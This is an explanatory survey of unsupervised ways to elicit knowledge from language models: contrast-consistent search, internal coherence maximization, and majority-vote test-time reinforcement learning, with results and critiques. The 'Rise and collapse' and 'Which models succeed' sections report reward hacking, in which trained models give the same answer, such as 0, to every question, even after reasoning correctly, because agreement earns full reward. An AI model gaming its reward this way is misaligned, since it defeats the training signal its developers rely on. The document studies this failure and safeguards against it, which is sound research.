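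*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five data sets on which CCS worked well, with average accuracies from 87% to 100%. Training on the consistency term alone gave only 60% to 70%, while the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%. A direction along which activations barely vary gives outputs near 0.5 for both halves of a contrast pair, which are consistent but useless. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, which helps when truth is one of the most salient features and hurts otherwise.

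Schouten and Bloem replace this loss with a search for directions where the two positions nearly cancel relative to how widely they spread. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. The method's accuracy was similar to that of CCS. It can still find a feature other than truth, because many features can change sign between the two halves.

### Repairs and their limits

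Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two halves of each pair, clustered these averages, and normalised each cluster separately. In the example above, this would subtract 3 from the "Banana" differences and 1 from the "Shed" differences, leaving nothing of the distracting feature for the probe to use. The truth signal should remain, because each pair has one true half and one false half, so truth should not affect the average.

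The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy in per cent. The last two rows concern a different problem, the choice of prompt. They use a set of true and false claims, with either a plain prompt or one that attributes the answers to a careful "Professor Smith".

| Test and method | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words, principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
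| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion, principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Plain prompt, CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| Professor prompt, CCS | 76 | 76 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four tests with an added distraction, but it made no real difference to the gap between the plain and professor prompts. A supervised probe scored 81% with either prompt, so the information was equally available, but the unsupervised probe found it more easily when the prompt mentioned a professor.

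Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, although many others fell to chance. They could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of three models, because CCS remained accurate with or without their repair. These findings don't affect the theorem, but they suggest that CCS's failure rate varies considerably with the model and the prompt.

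*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* also points out that CCS can fail when a data set has unequal numbers of each answer, and that every data set in the original experiments had equal numbers. Someone with truly unlabelled questions would not know whether the answers were balanced, which weakens the claim that CCS needs no labels.

CCS has not done well in later comparisons. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that it reached accuracies of 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between replies. These figures favour CCS because they come from the best layer of the model and the better of the two readings of the probe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) applies the tests with distracting features to a wider range of methods.

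### Truth and coherent belief

Burns and colleagues suggested adding more consistency rules. A rule about "and" would probably eliminate the "Banana" feature, because the last word of a prompt need not follow the laws of logic. But a person's beliefs can be logically consistent and still be false.

Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps predict what those people write. Burns had argued that a model would have few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represented the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be too many for this to work, but neither side has counted them.

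High accuracy on the original benchmarks could not have resolved this disagreement, because their answer keys mostly match what informed people would say. A probe that tracked human belief would score about as well as one that tracked truth. To tell the two apart, researchers would need questions that a model gets right and people get wrong, and an independent way to establish the answers.

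## Labelling data by making the labels fit together

Consistency alone does not single out truth, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for contrast-consistent search. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their paper *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describes internal coherence maximization (ICM), which adds a second requirement. ICM searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It uses the model's predictions instead of its activations, and it produces pseudo-labels that can be used for fine-tuning or as examples in a prompt.

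Wen and colleagues mostly used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They assume such a model has already learned concepts like mathematical correctness and helpfulness, so the labels only need to show it which one to apply.

### The two parts of the score

Let $D$ be a set of $N$ claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, each "true" or "false". The first part of the score, mutual predictability, is

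$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right)$$

To compute one term, the program puts all the other claims and their labels into the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to claim $i$'s label. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can use to predict them.

The second part counts contradictions:

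$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels of claims $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The rules are simple. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" can't be true together with "B is better than A". The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

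with $\alpha$ setting the weight of the first part.

Logical rules alone do little to determine which labels are correct. A rule that two paired claims can't both be true still allows every claim to be labelled false. Even if exactly one claim in each pair must be true, choosing it at random would satisfy the rule. Mutual predictability favours labels that express a single concept. But it can also favour giving every claim the same label, because language models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in a prompt, which makes each label easy to predict.

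This example uses four claims: an elephant is heavier than a mouse, a mouse is heavier than an elephant, a lorry is heavier than a bicycle, and a bicycle is heavier than a lorry. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so only 4 of the 16 possible sets of labels are consistent. The table shows scores for three of those and one inconsistent set, using invented probabilities and $\alpha = 1$.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the other three | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
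|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The correct labels score highest. The second row reverses every label, so its labels also follow a pattern, but the model predicts them less well because it has learned to associate the word "true" with true claims. The last row has the best mutual predictability and scores below the correct labels only because of its two contradictions, each of which the double sum counts twice.

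In practice, Wen and colleagues started with $\alpha = 50$. At that weight, the correct labels in the example would score −21.1 and the all-true labels −14.3, so the penalty would be too small to prevent the bad solution. They found that maximising the score left many contradictions, and added a search step that repairs them directly.

How much the rules matter depends on the task. Without them, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca, where the model compares two replies, the search nearly always ended up giving every example the same label.

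### The search

The program can't try every combination of labels for two thousand claims, so it builds up the set gradually.

1. It picks eight claims, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim. This can be one that already has a label, which allows it to correct early mistakes. Unlabelled claims with a logical link to labelled ones are far more likely to come up.
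3. It shows the model the claims labelled so far and gives the new claim whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. If two labels contradict each other, it tries every consistent combination for those two claims and adopts the best one if that raises the score.
5. It compares the new score with the old one. It always accepts an increase, and accepts a decrease with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in the score.

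$T$ is a search temperature, unrelated to the sampling temperature, and it falls from 10 as the search goes on. At the start, the program accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time. After 1,000 steps, it accepts such a change about 2% of the time. Accepting some lower scores early on lets the search move away from a poor set of labels.

When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong instead of random, Llama 3.1 8B lost only a moderate amount of accuracy on TruthfulQA, because later steps corrected many of the bad labels. But labelling the whole data set at random before searching worked badly, and the search often got stuck.

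### Comparison with human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compares ICM with other sources of labels on four tasks: checking solutions to GSM8K problems, judging answers on TruthfulQA, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two Alpaca replies, and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The models were Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each GPT-4o label is the majority vote of ten samples.

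| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (ground truth) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (ground truth) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 (ground truth) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of ground-truth labels on three tasks and beat human labels on the fourth, Alpaca. That comparison is a little unfair to the human labels, though, because each training example had one person's judgement, while the test answers came from a majority of four. Part of the difference may be noise in single judgements.

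On the gender task, five hired annotators were right on about 60% of the test pairs, against 80% for the model with ICM labels. On the training examples, the human labels obeyed the logical rule perfectly but were only 53.8% accurate. The method therefore worked on questions whose answers are known but that people mostly can't answer. This may be an easy case of its kind, since much of the text that models learn from carries its author's name. The result is weaker evidence about questions that nobody has answered in writing.

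Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant without human labels. They used ICM with Claude 3 Haiku to label about 6,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model (a model that scores replies for reinforcement learning) on those labels. They used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs and trained the final reward model on the whole set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. They then trained the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with each of these two reward models. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons with the human-supervised one, as judged by the reward model used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for far longer on more data, won 92% against the same human-supervised assistant.

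In a later experiment in the revised paper, which used 5,000 pairs of replies, ICM still did slightly better than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it did worse on average for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two hard parts of the test, most reward models scored close to chance, while Claude 4 Sonnet with human labels reached 66%. The human labels evidently supplied something that the model's own labels lacked. ICM still had a clear advantage where human labels were scarce, since its labels for 5,000 pairs gave better reward models than human labels for 512.

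### How much of the gain needs ICM

Much simpler methods come close to these results. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of ICM mattered. Their main alternative was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims without examples, and these labels become the examples in the next round's prompt. Bootstrapping and repairing contradictions together recovered 83–100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correct ones. Fine-tuning on such labels recovered 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

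Even random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap. Examples show a model the kind of task and what an answer looks like, even when the labels are wrong. The original prompts also ended in a space, which tends to make Llama predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space slightly improved the baseline without examples, so part of ICM's lead over that baseline came from a formatting problem.

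The TruthfulQA result has a more serious flaw. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if they had the same label in the answer key. If the model correctly labelled one of four false answers as false, the rule labelled the other three false as well, even if the model could not judge them by itself. This leaked some of the ground truth into a method that was supposed to use none.

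Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's results on the two data sets they tried, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 claims. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but someone without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues that they had had similar trouble.

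ICM also needs a lot of computation. Each time it considers a label, the model has to process every claim already labelled, so the work grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

All of these comparisons used roughly 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, ground-truth labels raised accuracy by around another 10 points, but the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some runs fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a large set of correct labels teaches a model new things, which its own labels can't do.

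### Coherent labels and accurate labels

ICM's labels work nearly as well as correct ones, even though some are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether this is because models tolerate a certain number of wrong labels. They introduced random errors into a set of labels until it was exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the random errors did much more damage than ICM's errors.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same with labels that represent the values of particular groups, such as the likely survey answers of people in Turkey or of American Democrats. They put the labels into prompts for Llama 3.1 70B as examples and measured how well it predicted the group's answers to other questions. On a survey of national opinion, it scored 71.7% with ICM labels and 71.2% with the real majority answers. On American political questions, it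 scored 81.9% and 81.0%. With labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors scattered at random, it scored roughly eight points lower on both, and on the national survey it did no better than with no examples.

Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence, more than accuracy, makes examples useful. The experiment supports this for labels of equal accuracy, but it doesn't show that coherent errors are harmless. An error that fits the other labels is one the model was already likely to make, so it won't obscure the task, but it won't correct the model either. A wrong concept applied throughout would presumably be as easy to learn as a right one.

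Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of how correct labels can arise when nobody supplies any. They treat the pretrained model as a prior, a probability distribution over complete sets of answers, and define a set's coherence as its log-probability. A more coherent set takes fewer bits to describe, so preferring it amounts to preferring the simpler hypothesis, with simplicity measured by the model's probabilities. They prove that, of all preferences of this type, the one whose prior is closest to the distribution of real answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. A pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that distribution.

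The theorem assumes that some correct labels exist alongside the unlabelled questions. For the case with none, Qiu and colleagues have only a conjecture. ICM's score also differs from their definition. For two labels, coherence is

$$\log P(y_1) + \log P(y_2 \mid y_1)$$

while mutual predictability is

$$\log P(y_1 \mid y_2) + \log P(y_2 \mid y_1)$$

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to two claims both being true, 10% to both being false, and 0% to only one being true. Each label then makes the other certain, so labelling both claims true and labelling both false each get a perfect mutual predictability of 0, even though the first labelling is nine times as probable. Labels can therefore predict each other perfectly even when the model gives them a low probability of being correct.

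Under either definition, the method depends on what the model already expects. If its training text contains a widespread mistake, correcting that mistake may make the labels less coherent. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that such techniques would bring out knowledge beyond what people believe.

### When the concept is not salient

Wen and colleagues built a test that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. That poem always counted as the better one. They told Llama 3.1 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than guessing. Making the labels more coherent could not have helped, because ICM can find a concept only if it is salient to the model, and the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

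Less artificial tasks vary in the same way. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models. For Mistral-7B, label accuracy on everyday moral questions rose from 67%, when the model answered without examples, to 96% with ICM. On utilitarian questions, it rose only from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of weighing consequences. But their sample question, whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek was more pleasant because a little brother giggled or because he got tired enough for a nap, requires little weighing. The concept behind the answer key may just be less prominent in the models. "Accuracy" here means agreement with crowdworkers, who for these questions came mostly from three English-speaking countries.

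In Mahbub and colleagues' survey data, ICM labels improved predictions a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions worse for Brazil. OLMo-3-7B, the smallest of the six models they tested, did worse with ICM labels than with no examples on three of four data sets. For groups that a model knows little about, Mahbub and colleagues suggest asking people the questions whose labels are hardest to predict from the other labels. This worked better than collecting the same number of human answers to arbitrary questions.

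### Three harder tests

Most of the benchmarks above have three advantages, and real tasks may lack all of them: no feature is more salient than the one researchers want, the data contain about as many true claims as false ones, and every question has an answer. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise tests that remove these advantages one at a time. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, covers prompting methods and probes on a model's activations, including contrast-consistent search and the top principal component. It also tests whether a probe trained on an easy labelled task, judging which of two numbers is larger, carries over to harder questions.

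The tests used bootstrapped few-shot labelling in place of ICM, because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it produced labels of similar accuracy at a much lower cost. The substitute is reasonable, but it makes the tests only indirect evidence about ICM. The tests also included no method that fine-tunes the model.

The first challenge was a salient distraction. The model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, and Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor gives an answer that matches one of them, chosen at random. This sentence lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, probably because a professor's agreement is more salient to the model than the other two cues. Laurito and colleagues'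 cluster normalisation, which had removed much of the effect of such distractions in their own tests, made no appreciable difference here.

Naturally occurring distractions did more harm. Canavan and colleagues took statements by politicians and others from a fact-checking site and asked whether each was factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. With comments from news sites, they asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, and most methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapped labelling was the exception, so a prompt that names the desired concept can sometimes overcome a more salient one, though it didn't for the political statements.

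To test the second challenge, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. Contrast-consistent search and the principal-component method got much worse only when all the solutions were correct. When all were wrong, both methods did as well as on balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. There is good reason to expect probes to fail at both extremes. If every solution is correct, every text ending in "True" is a true statement and every text ending in "False" is a false one, so subtracting each group's average should remove information about truth along with information about the last word. The same applies, with the labels reversed, if every solution is wrong. Without an explanation for the results, there is little basis for predicting how a probe will do on data whose balance is unknown.

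The third challenge mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

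where $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics, $P$ for the scores on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. The result is close to 1 if the political scores all lie near the middle of the mathematical ones, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores look the same. No method without labels for the task reached 0.6, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well (an AUROC above 0.8).

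Bootstrapped labelling ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels fit together well because anyone who has seen a few of them can predict the rest. The questions had no correct answer, but high mutual predictability does not indicate this. Contrast-consistent search failed differently, mainly learning to tell mathematics from politics.

### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

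Canavan and colleagues hoped that truth would be among a model's salient features even if it wasn't the most salient, so they combined up to 256 probes, either random ones or successive principal components. One version added each new probe if it agreed with the combination so far on more than half the claims, and subtracted it otherwise. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the number-comparison task. They also trained single probes on that task and the contrast-consistent loss together, so that the labels could exclude irrelevant features.

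Combining principal components was the only approach that followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning on the fact-checking data. It failed on the news comments, where toxicity still dominated. In the test with political opinions, a combination weighted by the easy task separated correct from incorrect mathematics less well than some simpler methods. Each idea helped in some cases, but none worked reliably across the three challenges. On a task without ground truth, a user could not tell whether the method they chose had worked.

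## Training on the majority answer

Majority voting improves the answers a user gets without changing the model. Researchers can also train the model on the winning answers, so that a single sample becomes about as good as a whole vote. In 2022, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reasoning chains that led to its own majority answers. Because these pseudo-labels came from the original model, the accuracy of its vote was the natural limit on what the method could achieve.

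*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead and took a new vote at every step. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

### From a vote to a reward

For each question, the model generates 64 answers, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label. The program then keeps 32 of them for training and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. This reward is called intrinsic because it depends only on the model's own outputs, whereas a gold reward would compare each answer with the ground truth.

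Zuo and colleagues mostly used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less probable if $A_i$ is negative.

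Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but in a group of eight samples, five give 12 and three give 15. The pseudo-label is 12, so the rewards are five 1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.625. Subtracting the mean gives each wrong answer 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 and each right one 0 − 0.625 = −0.625. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.48 turns these into +0.77 and −1.29. A reward based on the correct answer would have given the same numbers with opposite signs, so training on this vote pushes the model toward 12 and away from 15.

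If all eight samples agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing more from that question, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

### What TTRL gained

The table gives the average accuracy of single samples, in per cent, before and after TTRL. AMC, like AIME, is an American mathematics contest for school students. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark.

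| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

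The gains in mathematics were large, and they did not come only from memorising answers. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its scores also rose on the others. The gains on GPQA were small, perhaps because wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only four options.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish and present an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 32.5% of those at the second-hardest level, a pattern that mathematical ability alone is unlikely to explain. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072-token limit. After training on these problems, it solved 71.2% of them, and its responses averaged 624 tokens. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

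The trained models also became more accurate than the majority vote that supplied their first labels. On AMC, the average accuracy of single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points higher than that of the original model's majority vote over 16 answers. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to repeating the vote during training. As the model improves on questions where its vote is right, it also improves on others, and some of its wrong votes become right in later rounds. Both single-answer and majority-vote accuracy rose during training.

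Zuo and colleagues also argue that the rewards can be accurate even when the labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them did not match the wrong pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of 0. They call this a "lucky hit".

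The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose two of eight samples give the same wrong answer, five give other wrong answers and one is right. Five of the eight rewards are correct, but training makes only the repeated wrong answer more probable. The mean reward is 0.25, so the two samples with that answer each receive +0.75 before scaling, while the other six, including the right one, each receive −0.25.

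In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also doubt this explanation and argue that the same mechanism makes models converge too early. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, using either majority votes or the ground truth as labels, and tracked the share of samples that gave the most common answer. With majority votes, that share rose much faster and soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

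They also found a large gap between rewarding the majority answer and rewarding the correct one. TTRL brought Qwen2.5-7B to 22.1% on AIME 2024, 52.3% on AMC and 80.4% on MATH-500, while training on the same questions with correct answers brought it to 62.7%, 82.6% and 90.8%. Zuo and colleagues had reported that TTRL nearly matched training on correct answers, but they made that comparison on MATH-500, where the majority vote was already fairly accurate before training. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a model trained on the correct answers may have memorised many of them.

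### Rise and collapse

Most TTRL runs used small sets of questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried nearly the same reward on larger sets and tested the model on questions it had not trained on. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 16 problems 32 times each, and the majority answer to each problem served as its label. The training sets were DAPO (17,398 problems, mostly from a site for competition training), MATH (12,000 competition problems) and 919 older AIME problems. The test sets were AMC and the AIME papers from 2024 and 2025.

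The model's accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level with every training set. When trained on MATH or the AIME problems, the model matched one trained with gold rewards. When it trained on DAPO, its accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold rewards, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with gold rewards kept improving. The same happened with MATH when training went through the data more than twice. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed when it trained on DAPO.

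When accuracy fell, the intrinsic reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the model's token probabilities had moved. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by unrelated words. It gave the same answer in every sample, so it earned the full reward.

A model that answers 1 to every question earns as much reward as one that answers every question correctly, because the reward doesn't require different questions to have different answers. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a related proof for a single question. Under a majority reward, the probability of the favoured answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

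Shafayat and colleagues saw no such fall in accuracy when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to each problem, and the training signal disappeared, as it does whenever all the answers in a group agree. They suspect that a large training set is more dangerous because new problems keep arriving and the model can't settle on a separate answer to each one. It would instead learn a rule that produces agreement on all of them, and the simplest such rule is to ignore the question.

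### Which models succeed

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority rewards on Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 training problems. The majority answer to each problem came from 16 samples, and the model trained on eight of them. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had used the ground truth to remove problems that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts.

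Even so, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving, and it had been trained on about a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text before the experiment. It improved with both mathematics and science problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics as its reward rose.

By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was answering 0 to science problems regardless of their content. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it calculated the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the samples agreed. Unlike the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained, this one still reasoned coherently. It could evidently solve the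 problems, but the vote counts only final answers, so the reward did not depend on whether the answer followed from the reasoning.

TTRL raised the same Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 61.6%, but Zuo and colleagues tested the model on the questions it had trained on, while Rahman and colleagues used separate ones. This difference could explain why the two results seem to conflict, because a model can become more reliable on a fixed set of questions without learning anything that helps with new ones.

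Rahman and colleagues link success to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers, as judged by OpenAI's o3. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, and Llama reached the maximum reward much sooner. They take this as a sign of memorisation. These measurements come from training on eight problems with gold rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about majority voting.

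Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 43,500 mathematics problems with full worked reasoning. Training on majority votes then improved the model modestly, and much more if they had trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help, with or without the extra text. Majority rewards can therefore work on a suitably prepared model. But the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so the preparation relied on ground truth even though the majority-vote training did not.

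These results don't yet amount to a general rule, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

### Safeguards that use only the model's answers

The simplest safeguard is to stop updating the labels. Shafayat and colleagues took one majority vote on each question with the original model and used the stored answers as labels throughout training. This made training much more stable and did about as well as repeated voting. It also removes the incentive to give every question the same answer, because the stored labels differ from question to question. However, wrong labels are never corrected, and the model can't benefit from the improving votes that Zuo and colleagues credit for much of TTRL's success.

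Another option is to leave out questions with uncertain pseudo-labels. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO questions where the original model's most common answer had the largest share of the votes. Over three passes through this subset, accuracy did not collapse, and it reached about the same level as training with gold rewards on all of DAPO. The share of answers earning the reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little for the model to learn or exploit. They say longer training could still cause collapse.

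Filtering by agreement also keeps questions on which the model is consistently wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a majority answer as a positive label only if it meets strict criteria, and adds negative labels to steer the model away from unlikely answers.

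Before counting votes, Yang and colleagues drop samples that the model generated with low confidence. They also give less weight to questions whose samples contain very few different answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, these changes raised TTRL's accuracy by 1.5 points on AIME 2024, 4.2 on AMC and 1.1 on MATH-500, which closed a small part of the gap to training with gold rewards.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses majority votes across paraphrased questions. The model answers both the original question and a reworded one, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. Training is then less likely to reward an error that depends on the wording. A second version of the method takes its labels from a "teacher", a copy of the model whose parameters are updated more slowly, so an error the model suddenly starts making doesn't immediately change the labels. The table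 gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Ground truth | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Vote on the other wording | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
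| Slow teacher's vote on the other wording | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three versions beat the ordinary vote on three of the four tests and did slightly worse on AIME. The GSM8K column is weak evidence about reasoning. The untrained model scored 27.8% on these grade-school problems and 72.4% on much harder ones, so training must have fixed something more basic, such as how the model presented its answers.

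Zhang and colleagues report stable training where other label-free methods collapsed, but they acknowledge that in the paraphrase version the labels still come from the model being trained. If a misconception leads the model to the same wrong answer however the question is worded, that answer will win the vote on both the original and the reworded question. The method makes it harder for training to produce a model that answers 0 to everything, but such a model would still earn the full reward, since it would answer 0 to the reworded question too.

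### Detecting when correct answers disappear

Average accuracy can hide losses on individual questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL with three small models. Across two benchmarks, the models could solve 44.5% of problems from the start and still could after training, got worse at 21.6%, and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. Most of the benefit was therefore sharpening, meaning that the models more often gave answers they already favoured.

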